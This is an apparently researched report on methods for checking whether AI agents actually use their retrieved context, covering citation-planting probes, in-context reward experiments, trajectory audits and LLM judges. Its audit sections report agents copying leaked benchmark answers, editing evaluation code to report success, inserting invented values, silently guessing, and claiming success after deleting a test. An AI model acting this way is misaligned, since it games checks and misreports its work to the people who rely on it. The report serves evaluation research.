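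With the smaller model on NQ, training on this reward produced 45.3% exact matches, against 35.2% for Search-R1, and cut the average number of searches from 3.28 to 2.09. In the replacement test, 3.4% of answers stayed the same, a small difference from Search-R1's 4.9%. Human annotators found a larger difference when they judged the correct answers that each model gave after searching. The evidence fully supported 73.3% of these answers for Search-G1 and 47.2% for Search-R1. Without the part of the reward that depends on *d*, Search-G1's figure was 45.0%.

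The annotators judged whether the evidence supported each answer, not whether the evidence caused the answer. They also read a different set of correct answers for each method. On 600 questions that every method attempted, the researchers scored each method by how often it answered correctly, with less credit for answers that the evidence only partly supported. Search-G1 scored 0.360, almost the same as the 0.355 scored by an agent trained with GPT-5 as the judge of evidence. The readouts' main advantage over such a judge is therefore that training doesn't need to call another model to score each attempt.

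### Moving a citation with four words

Changing the context can also test whether a citation identifies the passage that the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents. They took short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added each one to another document and ran the model again. The old statement reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

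Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this *planting probe* on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. They always choose the four words with the most characters.
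3. The model answers again with the same instructions. A program finds the sentence that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which originally mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

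On NQ, the citation moved for 52 of 371 statements, or 14.0%. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other benchmarks that use Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one that uses web pages. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the models, prompts and methods of choosing the words were different. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the runs in which the old statement reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every run. They did so because the model had already written the four words once and was likely to write them again. They found the words in 60–74% of answers even when nothing had been planted.

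#### What would have happened without the planted words

A moved citation is evidence of the planted words' effect only if the model wouldn't have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control in which they don't plant the words, and subtract one rate from the other. They tried the probe on three kinds of passage. The results on NQ show how much the control can matter:

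| Passage that received the words | What counts as a citation | With planted words | Without planted words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited | The matching sentence cites it | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| Taken from another question | The matching sentence cites it | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | Any sentence cites it | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |
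| Already cited for another sentence | The matching sentence cites it | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | +13.0 points |

If the original answer didn't cite a retrieved passage, Khan and Bhuyan could work out the control result without running the model. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always produces the same output for the same prompt, so it again doesn't cite that passage for that statement. A passage from another question does require a run, because adding it changes the prompt even without the planted words. They ran that control 7,625 times, and the models cited the foreign passage 17 times.

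The third row of the table is misleading because its high citation rates are a decrease. The researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited for another sentence, and in this row they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, so the rate was 100% before they planted any words. Afterward, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of runs across the four benchmarks, a drop of 10 to 21 points. The last row uses the stricter measure and shows an effect similar to those in the first two rows, although it covers only 69 statements.

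#### Whether outcome rewards improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan then ran the probe on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three existing search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR. On NQ, the citation moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' statements, compared with 14.0% for the original model. No agent was significantly better than the original model on any of the four benchmarks, and R-Search was significantly worse on one, by 3.0 points.

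The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it would probably have found a large improvement but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The result also applies only when the agents can't search. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison. This may have put the agents at a disadvantage, since they were trained to search for more evidence. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, against 30% for the original model, and the probe can't test citations when a model doesn't answer.

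The model may have taken an answer from the context even when its citation moved. In the Heath Ledger case, the answer never changed. The model could have taken it from the article about Ledger, cited that article correctly the first time, and then cited the wrong passage when two passages contained similar words. The probe shows that the model's citation is an unreliable guide to the source of the answer, but doesn't identify that source.

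The moved citations also have a more charitable explanation. The instructions tell the model to answer from the passages, and the added words give the passage part of the answer, so a model that cites it may be following those instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so some of the effect may come from where the words appear.

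### Changing the rewards shown in a prompt

*In-context reinforcement learning* puts some of a model's earlier attempts at a task in each new prompt, along with the reward each one earned. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement has to come from the prompt. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the rewards contribute to that improvement. They compared prompts with true rewards, flipped rewards (which label the best attempts as the worst), random rewards and no rewards.

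The paper's main experiment tested one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, on two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the paper reports results for three. The model did better when it saw earlier attempts than when it saw none, and changing or removing the rewards made little difference. Even with flipped rewards, it scored well above the version with no earlier attempts. None of the differences between true rewards and random or missing ones was statistically significant. But with only 40 tasks per benchmark, the experiment can't rule out moderate effects. On one programming benchmark, true rewards could have raised the share of tests passed by as much as 13 percentage points compared with no rewards.

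In this experiment the model's attempts accumulated, so prompts with different rewards could also contain different attempts. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every version of a prompt contained the same five attempts. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each of the two programming benchmarks, giving 360 combinations of model and task. In 213, including the attempts with their true rewards worked no better than including no attempts. In another 133, it worked better than including no attempts, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. True rewards gave the best result in only 14. Ties count against the true rewards, so the 133 may include combinations in which every version with attempts scored the same.

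Qwen-3.5-9B became slightly more likely to repeat an attempt with a high reward and slightly less likely to repeat one with a low reward, but this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of including the attempt in the prompt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect than its reward and more than quadrupled how often the model repeated it.

On one programming benchmark, damaging the code in the attempts barely changed the model's average score. The score was 0.245 with intact attempts from earlier in the experiment, 0.243 when the researchers shuffled the lines of code, and 0.242 when they inserted a token that broke the program. With attempts at a different task, it fell by about half, to 0.122. The model seems to benefit from seeing roughly what an attempt at this task looks like, even if the attempt doesn't work.

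In these experiments, the model depended heavily on one part of the prompt and very little on another part beside it, which complicates the question of whether it uses its context. The format of the information may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards on ScienceWorld with labels such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the labels did reduce the model's performance. An evaluator who finds that a model ignores a number should therefore check whether it also ignores the same information in words.

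### When a changed answer is misleading

All of these experiments give the model an unusual input, which may itself change the answer. CIPO, a training method, blocks the model's attention to the text instead of deleting it, but that is also an unusual condition. A useful control would be to delete an equally long passage that is irrelevant to the answer. If this changes the answer almost as often as deleting the evidence does, the missing evidence isn't the main cause.

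Deletion can also miss real context use. Suppose an agent reads a lease and writes "the tenant must give 30 days' notice" in its reasoning. If the evaluator then deletes the lease but keeps the reasoning, the agent can copy its answer from that reasoning. The test would count the answer as independent of the lease even though the lease was its source.

Cheng and colleagues checked for this by deleting the reasoning as well. On NQ, the share of answers that changed rose only from 72.4% to 74.7% for the smaller model, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for the larger one. The two versions of the test agreed on about 95% of runs. But these agents wrote little, averaging roughly 80 to 150 tokens per question. The problem could be much larger for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, because it has many more chances to write down the answer before the evaluator deletes the evidence.

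Replacement has the opposite weakness, because a model can follow the change by copying a number without working out what it refers to. Changing the landlord's notice period instead of the tenant's would help expose such copying. A model that read the tenant's clause should keep its answer, while one that copies the first number it finds will change its answer if the landlord's clause comes first. The trajectory may also help if the model wrote down which clause it was quoting.

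## What people find when they read sampled trajectories

An evaluator can read a trajectory without running the model again and may notice behaviour that no experiment was designed to detect. But reading gives weaker evidence about causes than an experiment does.

### Preparing an audit

Two guides describe how to do this reading systematically. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stating a purpose, organising the records, exploring them, narrowing the question, building an automated scanner, validating it and using the results. The four principles in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) are to decide what the analysis should establish, confirm that the records are complete, check the labels against human judgement, and relate the labels to the outcomes.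 Both guides are mainly for researchers who will have a language model do most of the reading, but someone auditing context use by hand needs nearly all the same steps.

The auditor starts by fixing the claim to be tested. A good claim specifies which runs count and which part of the context matters, such as "When this agent correctly answers a question about a notice period, it takes the number from the lease." "The agent uses its documents" is too vague. The claim also determines how much proof the audit needs. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, someone looking for coding agents that delete databases needs only a few confirmed incidents, so the main danger is missing one. Someone estimating how often an agent reads the lease also has to worry about false alarms.

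Since the claim concerns correct answers, the auditor should next draw a random sample of the correct runs. Dubois and colleagues also suggest targeted samples, such as successful runs with suspiciously few steps, or runs from models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Targeted samples are useful for finding shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts in them is a poor estimate of the share among all runs, so an auditor who uses both methods should report the results separately.

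It helps to read some runs before settling on the labels. To count refusals in a cybersecurity test, Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This missed many refusals, because models phrased them in different ways. They later noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they widened their definition. An auditor who searched for "the lease says" would likewise miss runs in which the model writes "under clause 14". The runs used to develop the labels shouldn't count towards the final result, because the definitions were fitted to them.

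To check context use, an auditor also needs the instructions the agent received and the full text of everything the tools returned. The run about Hoyer and Henry was hard to label because the paper printed only part of a passage.

### Labelling one trajectory

Suppose a letting company has an agent that answers questions by searching the company's files. Someone asks how many days' notice the tenant of 14 Mill Lane must give before moving out. The invented trajectory goes as follows:

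1. The agent writes that it needs to find the lease, and that notice periods are usually 30 days.
2. It searches for "14 Mill Lane tenant notice". The search returns the company's help page, which says that most tenants must give 60 days' notice, and the first page of the lease, which doesn't mention notice.
3. It opens the whole lease. Clause 14 requires 90 days' notice from the landlord and 60 from the tenant.
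4. It writes that the tenant has to give 60 days' notice.
5. It answers "60 days", which is correct.

The auditor should locate the evidence before reading the model's reasoning, so that the reasoning doesn't influence where the auditor looks. Here the evidence is clause 14, which the agent received in step 3. If the agent had opened only the first page, the lease could not have been the source of its answer.

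The auditor then checks whether the reasoning uses that evidence. The model writes the number 60 immediately after the clause, which is some evidence that it used the clause. Mentioning a detail found only in the clause, such as the landlord's 90 days, would be stronger evidence, but the model mentions none.

The model is unlikely to have recalled the 60-day answer from memory, since its first guess was 30 days, and the question doesn't contain the number. The answer very probably came from something the agent retrieved. But the help page also contains that number, and the agent saw it before opening the lease, so the record doesn't show whether the agent used the lease, the help page or both.

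For the claim about the lease, the right label is therefore "can't tell". Small changes to the record would lead to a different label:

| Change to the record | Label |
|---|---|
| The model writes that clause 14 gives the tenant 60 days | From the lease |
| The help page says 30 days | From the lease |
| The agent never opens the whole lease | From another retrieved source |
| The agent answers "60 days" without searching | From memory or a guess |
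| The model's first guess is 60 days | Can't tell, and memory is now possible too |

Without a "can't tell" option, many readers would probably choose "from the lease", because the clause is there and the answer matches it. The option also makes the uncertainty easy to report. If 150 of 200 runs took the number from the lease, 20 took it from elsewhere and 30 were undecidable, then between 75% and 90% of the sampled runs used the lease.

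The auditor could test the undecidable runs by changing the tenant's notice period in clause 14 to 75 days, leaving the help page unchanged and running the agent again. An answer of 75 days would show that the agent follows the lease when the two sources disagree.

### Comparing two readers

A second person who hasn't seen the first reader's labels should label some of the same runs, to check that the labels don't depend too much on who is reading. Dubois and colleagues recommend that readers not know which result the researchers expect, and that researchers checking their own work shuffle the order of the runs.

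The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that both readers labelled the same way. It can be misleading if one label is very common. Suppose two readers each label 45 of 50 runs "from the lease" and give the other five a different label, which we'll call "other". They agree on 42 "lease" runs and two "other" runs, so their agreement is 88%. But if each had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

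kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The readers agree on very few of the runs that didn't use the lease, which are the most important ones to find in an audit.

A real comparison comes from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle customers' requests according to an airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues checked its 50 tasks by hand for errors and ambiguities and flagged 25, then discovered that a team at Amazon had already done a similar check and flagged 24. The teams agreed on 41 tasks, or 82%, and disagreed on the other nine. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is 0.64, almost twice as high as in the lease example even though the raw agreement is lower.

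### Audits that found shortcuts

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They analysed the records of 2,184 of those runs, about a tenth, from four benchmarks. A language model did most of the reading, and people checked samples of the runs it flagged.

In eight cases, all on a web-research benchmark called AssistantBench, an agent found the reference answer to its question. Some agents found it in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, and others found it in a research paper. Kirgis and colleagues later described such agents as copying the answers, but the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues print are less clear:

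- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looking for files on the dog genome, found its own question on Hugging Face. It noted that the page seemed to belong to a benchmark and went on searching.
- The same model, asked for the closest eatery to a state park that was open at 11pm on Wednesdays, found the answer "McDonald's" in the dataset. It then searched for evidence that this was right.
- GPT-4.1 came across the answer to a question about paintball in Cologne in a summary of a paper, but submitted a blank answer.

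Only the McDonald's example looks like copying, but the printed record ends while the agent is still checking. An auditor therefore needs separate labels for finding an answer and using it. There could also be more than eight cases. The researchers report human checks for other categories of behaviour but not for cheating. They checked only flagged runs, so they couldn't estimate how many cases the model had missed.

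Unsupported answers were far more common. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, but the judge flagged 67.0% of unsuccessful answers and 44.7% of successful ones because the agent hadn't retrieved everything needed to support them. One agent, for example, found the closest bar and asserted that it had wheelchair access without checking any source. People who checked 49 flagged runs agreed with 87% of the flags. If that rate also holds for successful answers, at least 39% of them went beyond what the agent had found.

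This comparison follows the fourth principle of Kirgis and colleagues, to work out how common a behaviour is among successes and among failures. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs doesn't inflate the score, but unsupported answers also appeared in many successful runs. Under the same principle, such comparisons shouldn't be treated as causal. On AssistantBench, agents that checked their answer against a second source succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the others. Checking may have helped, but questions with several good sources may also be easier.

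Other agents skipped the work they had been told to do. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. When one agent couldn't run a simulation comparing two methods of scheduling computing jobs, it wrote that it would give "the most plausible answers" based on how the methods typically behave. Another agent edited the code to insert invented values. The first case is unusually easy to label because the agent wrote that it was guessing, and a silent guess would be much harder to catch.

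Kirgis and colleagues collected more cases by reading hundreds of records and comparing what they found with reports from other evaluators:

- On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, some agents looked in the git history, a log of changes to the code, and found a later version in which the bug was already fixed.
- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents found online write-ups containing the exact strings they were supposed to discover.
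- An agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the scripts.
- Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it would report success.

The example of the figure comes from Kapoor and colleagues, so it isn't independent of their other findings. The collection also gives little idea of how often such things happen, because the researchers were looking for examples rather than estimating rates.

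Most of these agents did use their context, in the same sense as an agent that copies benchmark answers from it. The auditor therefore has to specify in the claim which material the task was meant to test. For SWE-bench, this is the faulty code and the bug description.

Sometimes the shortcut is in the context before the agent does anything. Kapoor and colleagues used an official τ-Bench agent whose prompt included worked examples. After finishing their runs, they discovered that some of these examples came from the test itself, so they discarded the agent's results.

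### Audits that found none

In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 362 questions about large collections of workplace documents. Each question has a single numerical answer that an agent must work out from several files. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 215 correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 198. The researchers inspected all 413 correct trajectories by hand for cases where the agent had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning, and found none.

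They also scanned the commands in all 724 runs by the two models, including the failed ones. In a few runs the agent searched the entire test environment, but all of those runs ended in wrong answers. No correct run opened a file containing reference answers or another model's results. The scores are also evidence against a shortcut that works on every question, since all eight models they tested failed the same 56 questions. They don't rule out a shortcut that works on only a few questions.

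These trajectories are easier to judge than the one about 14 Mill Lane because, when a program calculates the answer from a file, a reader can often see from the code that a different number in the file would have produced a different result. Reading the code is then close to running an experiment in which the number is changed, provided that the agent submits what the program returns. In one correct run, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that read tables from the files, dropped incomplete years and calculated a growth rate of 51%. Other models took figures from the wrong part of the table or made an arithmetic mistake that turned 51% into 151%.

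The median number of tool calls in correct runs was 12 for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini. The researchers cite these counts as a further sign of real work, but they are a weaker sign than the code, because in the Search-G1 experiments the number of searches barely predicted whether an answer depended on the evidence.

The result is reassuring about this benchmark but is weaker evidence of how these models behave elsewhere. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had already removed questions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer without the documents and rewritten those whose wording made the evidence too easy to find. The people who built the benchmark did the audit themselves and mention no second reader. A reader can check fairly objectively whether an agent opened an answer file, but has to judge whether it followed "the intended reasoning", so a measure of agreement between readers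 would have been useful.

#### Checking every step with a program

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used a program instead of a human reader. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on logic puzzles, with a reward that depended only on the final answer and its format. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", but with made-up words for the properties. The model must decide which of four statements follows from them.

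The researchers ran the trained model four times on each of 500 new puzzles, and it answered correctly in 1,768 of the 2,000 runs. Their program extracted every plain assertion in those runs, such as "Alice is a mammal", and skipped hypothetical ones. A theorem prover then checked whether each assertion followed from the puzzle, and 94.6% of the roughly 89,000 assertions did.

This is good evidence that the model used its context. Because the words are made up, the model can't have learned the facts about them in training, and random guessing would be right only a quarter of the time. It is also evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily produce reasoning that has little to do with the question.

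A run contained 50.5 assertions on average, so the 5.4% that failed the check still amount to between two and three per correct run. The check compares each assertion with the puzzle as a whole, so an assertion can pass even if the model had no good reason to make it at that point. A stricter test checked whether the final answer followed from what the model had already asserted, and 89.4% of the correct runs passed. The researchers regard the other 10.6% as an upper limit on unsupported answers, because the program misses some valid arguments, such as ruling out the other three options.

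Few audits of context use could work this way, because the program has to be able to translate the context into logic, and the reasoning has to be made of simple statements. A lease is too hard to translate, and reasoning about it is too complex. The model can also answer a question about a lease correctly from memory.

### What failed runs show

People who read trajectories often find explanations for a wrong answer other than the agent failing to use its context. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents built on nine models. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, writing something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided" in about 30% of their messages.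 Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn.

An auditor could easily mislabel these runs. An agent that refuses a task may never open the relevant file, but the auditor can infer little from this about whether the agent would use the file if it took on the task. Complaints about missing information are more informative, because the auditor can check whether the information was there and the agent overlooked it.

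Sometimes the agent couldn't access the material. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Sometimes the agent used its context correctly but the benchmark marked it wrong. In nine of the 25 faulty τ-Bench tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy the agent had received, so an agent could lose credit for following the policy. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded all 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

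*AGORA* labelled every wrong run by the type of error. Three types accounted for most of the errors in nearly all the models: skipping a required document, opening the right files but taking the wrong value from them, and ignoring a requirement in the question. Fabricated answers and forgotten findings affected fewer than 12% of the questions for each of the five strongest models, but about 40% for the small models.

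The first two labels call for different remedies. An agent that skips documents needs to search more thoroughly, while one that takes the wrong value needs to read more carefully. GPT-5.5's most common problem was running out of time, turns or room in its context window, which happened on 24.6% of the questions.

#### Near misses on CL-bench

*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn something new from their context. Experts wrote its 1,899 tasks around material that is obscure or absent from the public internet. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when their contexts were removed. The strongest models solved just under 24% with the contexts, so by the formula for closed-book tests, at least 96% of GPT-5.1's successes needed the context.

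Counting every failed task as a failure to use the context would exaggerate the problem, because each task has an average of 16.6 criteria and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B missed three or fewer criteria in 48.3% of the tasks it failed, and five or fewer in 72.6%. In many of these failures, the model seems to have used much of the context but missed a formatting rule, an exception or some other detail.

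The missed details were probably available to the model. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of 17,502 CL-bench requirements back to the task or its context. Most of these were stated outright. Only 0.4% could not be derived from the context, and the remaining 4.1% came with too little text to judge.

These two results come from comparing answers and requirements with the context, without reading the models' reasoning. They can't show whether a model missed a rule or noted it and then failed to apply it 2,000 words later. Reading the reasoning traces of the near misses might show which happened.

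### Whether better benchmarks would make reading unnecessary

A sceptic could say that most of these shortcuts come from faults in the benchmarks. On this view, the evaluator should block web pages that contain the answers and delete any git history that contains the fix. A correct answer on a well-built benchmark would then be enough evidence without reading the trajectory.

Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt it can work in practice. As tasks become longer and agents have more freedom, even careful designers can't predict every shortcut. The τ-Bench leak supports their doubt, since the test examples were in the benchmark's official code and the researchers didn't notice until they had run the agent.

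AGORA is the best evidence for the sceptic, because its designers took many precautions and their audit found no shortcuts. But they could not tell whether the precautions had worked until they read the trajectories. Reading therefore complements better design. When an audit reveals a shortcut, the designers can remove it and check the repair with another audit. A benchmark that has passed several audits probably needs less reading than a new one, although a more capable agent may still find a shortcut that earlier agents missed.

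Another objection is that only results matter, so an agent that finds an unexpected route to the right answer deserves full credit. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, which depends on whether its success would survive a small change in circumstances. An agent that takes the notice period from the help page will be right for tenants whose leases follow the company's usual terms and wrong for the others.

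## How well language models judge context use from trajectories

One person can read 200 trajectories but not 20,000, so large audits hand most of the reading to an LLM judge. The judge's labels are useful only if the auditor knows how often they are wrong. In published tests, judges have ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Their accuracy seems to depend partly on how obvious the cases were and what evidence the human labelers used.

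### Building a judge

A judge can read a whole trajectory or one piece of it. *RH-Detect* (2026) gives the judge a whole transcript and asks about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also gives its judge a whole session, but it numbers every command and requires the judge to list the ones that carried out the hack, so a reviewer can go straight to them. A judge can also read just one retrieved passage and the reasoning that follows it.

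Giving the judge only a small part of the trajectory keeps the prompt short but can hide the answer's real source. In the trajectory about 14 Mill Lane, "60 days" appeared on a help page and then again in the lease. A judge given only the lease and the next block of reasoning would probably label the answer "from the lease". With the whole trajectory, it could also identify the help page as a possible source.

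The wording of the question matters too. *RH-Detect* prompts the judge for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the run flagged, so the auditor can set the threshold for flagging later. "Did the agent use the lease?" is a poor question because the judge can answer it by guessing. It would be better to have the judge quote the passage that contains the answer, list every earlier place where the same answer appears, and only then choose a label. The judge also needs the full text of everything the tools returned, as a human reader does.

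The auditor then compares the judge's labels with labels from people. Suppose people have labelled 200 runs of a lease-reading agent and found 40 in which the answer didn't come from the lease. The judge flags 30 of those 40, and also flags 8 of the other 160. Its *sensitivity*, the share of the 40 runs that it flags, is 75%. Its *specificity*, the share of the other 160 that it leaves unflagged, is 95%. It agrees with people on 182 of the 200 runs, or 91%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 80%. The auditor can also use the sensitivity and specificity to correct the judge's overall count for its errors.

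Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports that an additional judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%, so the labels depend little on the choice of judge.

A judge may also be lenient towards models from its own family. *BAITBENCH* tests this by comparing two judges on agents from neither family, then checking whether the gap between the judges changes on agents from their own families. Suppose a GPT judge flags 60% of the unrelated agents' runs and a Claude judge flags 55%. If the GPT judge flags only 50% of the GPT agents' runs while the Claude judge still flags 55%, the gap has moved by 10 points in favour of the GPT agents.

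Docent and Inspect Scout help people run judges over large collections of trajectories. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Docent's makers used it to find benchmark problems that no agent could solve and models that ignored their instructions. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute, runs *scanners* that each look for a particular behaviour across many logs. Dubois and colleagues used it to build their refusal scanner.

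*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from Transluce, the research organisation that makes Docent, found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, which gave a judge an easy clue. An agent that recalls a notice period from memory but cites the lease may leave no such clue.

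### Three checks on a search agent

The most direct published attempt to have models judge context use comes from Zhou and colleagues, who score each of their three checks on a search agent's trajectory differently:

- **Thought to search.** A model trained to recognise *entailment*, meaning that one text follows from another, checks whether the query follows from the reasoning before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately judges whether the query is a reasonable response to that reasoning.
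- **Information to thought.** Claude reads the retrieved information and the next block of reasoning, and outputs 1 if the reasoning considers the information and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Thought to answer.** A program checks whether the text of the answer appears in the last block of reasoning. The entailment model provides a second score.

The information-to-thought check uses an ambiguous question. The paper defines a faithful thought as a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the new information, but the question in the printed prompt is only whether the model "considers the retrieved information".

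In one of the paper's examples, an agent needed the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, and its search returned an article naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker. The agent then wrote that there was no information about her husband. This is clearly a failure under the definition, but a judge following the prompt could reasonably output 1, because the agent seems to have considered the passage and misread it.

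The thought-to-answer check is more objective but cruder. If the last block of reasoning contains "the notice period is probably not 30 days" and the agent answers "30 days", the answer passes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also fail a sound answer that paraphrases the reasoning.

They applied the checks to several existing agents. These are the results on NQ, using Claude for the first two checks and text matching for the third:

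| Agent | Exact-match accuracy | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8% | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

Search-R1's information-to-thought score was lower, at 0.564, on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents trained only on correct answers don't fully incorporate the evidence they retrieve.

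#### The checkpoint that writes little

The first two rows describe two versions of Search-R1 with almost the same accuracy. The second also received a reward for producing the required format, and its information-to-thought score was 44 points lower. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that this version ignores its documents and answers from memory.

Zhou and colleagues found a simpler explanation when they read the agent's trajectories. After receiving documents, the agent often wrote only that it needed to find the answer, and then searched again. It tended to continue until it reached the search limit and had to answer. Its last block of reasoning often restated the question, which explains why so few of its answers appeared there.

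The low scores therefore show only that this agent rarely *writes* about its documents. Its accuracy suggests that it does use them. The starting model answers only 13.4% of NQ questions correctly without retrieval, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to answer without search reaches 29.7%. Even if the format-rewarded agent could answer 29.7% from memory, the bounds for closed-book tests imply that at least 39% of its correct answers needed the search results. If it could answer only 13.4%, the minimum would be 73%.

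A judge that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect context use that the model doesn't write down. An auditor comparing two agents should therefore check how much each one writes before treating a lower score as evidence of less context use.

#### What the agreement figures compare

The paper reports high agreement for several of its scores, but most of these figures measure agreement between two automatic scorers. The information-to-thought figures compare Claude with a smaller judge trained on Claude's labels, and the thought-to-search figures compare Claude with the entailment model. The thought-to-answer figures compare the entailment model with text matching, and the two agreed on only 75.6% of Search-R1's NQ cases. Zhou and colleagues inspected the disagreements and found that the entailment model often rejected sound answers because they were short phrases.

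The reported kappa of 0.058 between Claude and the entailment model on Search-R1's NQ searches is also hard to interpret. The two scorers agreed 94.7% of the time. If they passed 93.5% and 95.1% of searches, kappa should be about 0.5, so the small number of failures, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason for low kappas, wouldn't explain the figure. The scores and kappas may have been calculated over different units.

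People checked only the information-to-thought labels. One of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 87 (kappa 0.74), the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 85 (kappa 0.70) and the small judge on 91 (kappa 0.82). This is encouraging, but with 100 examples, an observed agreement of 87% means the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 92%. No second person labelled the examples, and the paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity against the human labels.

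Claude Sonnet 3.7 also changed 8% of its labels when it labelled the same 3,000 cases again, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling. An auditor could run the judge several times and send the cases with conflicting labels to a person.

The small judge agreed with Claude on 88.0% of cases for the standard Search-R1 on NQ but only 73.2% for the format-rewarded version, a different style of agent. A judge that works well on one agent may therefore need new human labels before an auditor uses it on another.

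#### Training on the checks

Zhou and colleagues then used the checks as rewards, in a method they call VERITAS. Asking Claude about every attempt during training would have been slow and expensive, so they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 label 27,000 examples and used 24,000 of them to train the small judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They dropped the thought-to-search check because agents already did well on it. In the version that combines the other two, the full reward is

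reward = exact match + 0.05 × information to thought + 0.02 × thought to answer

A correct answer therefore earns at least 14 times as much reward as passing both checks. For the first pass through the training data, the agent received only the reward for correct answers. The researchers then gradually increased the other rewards during the next half pass.

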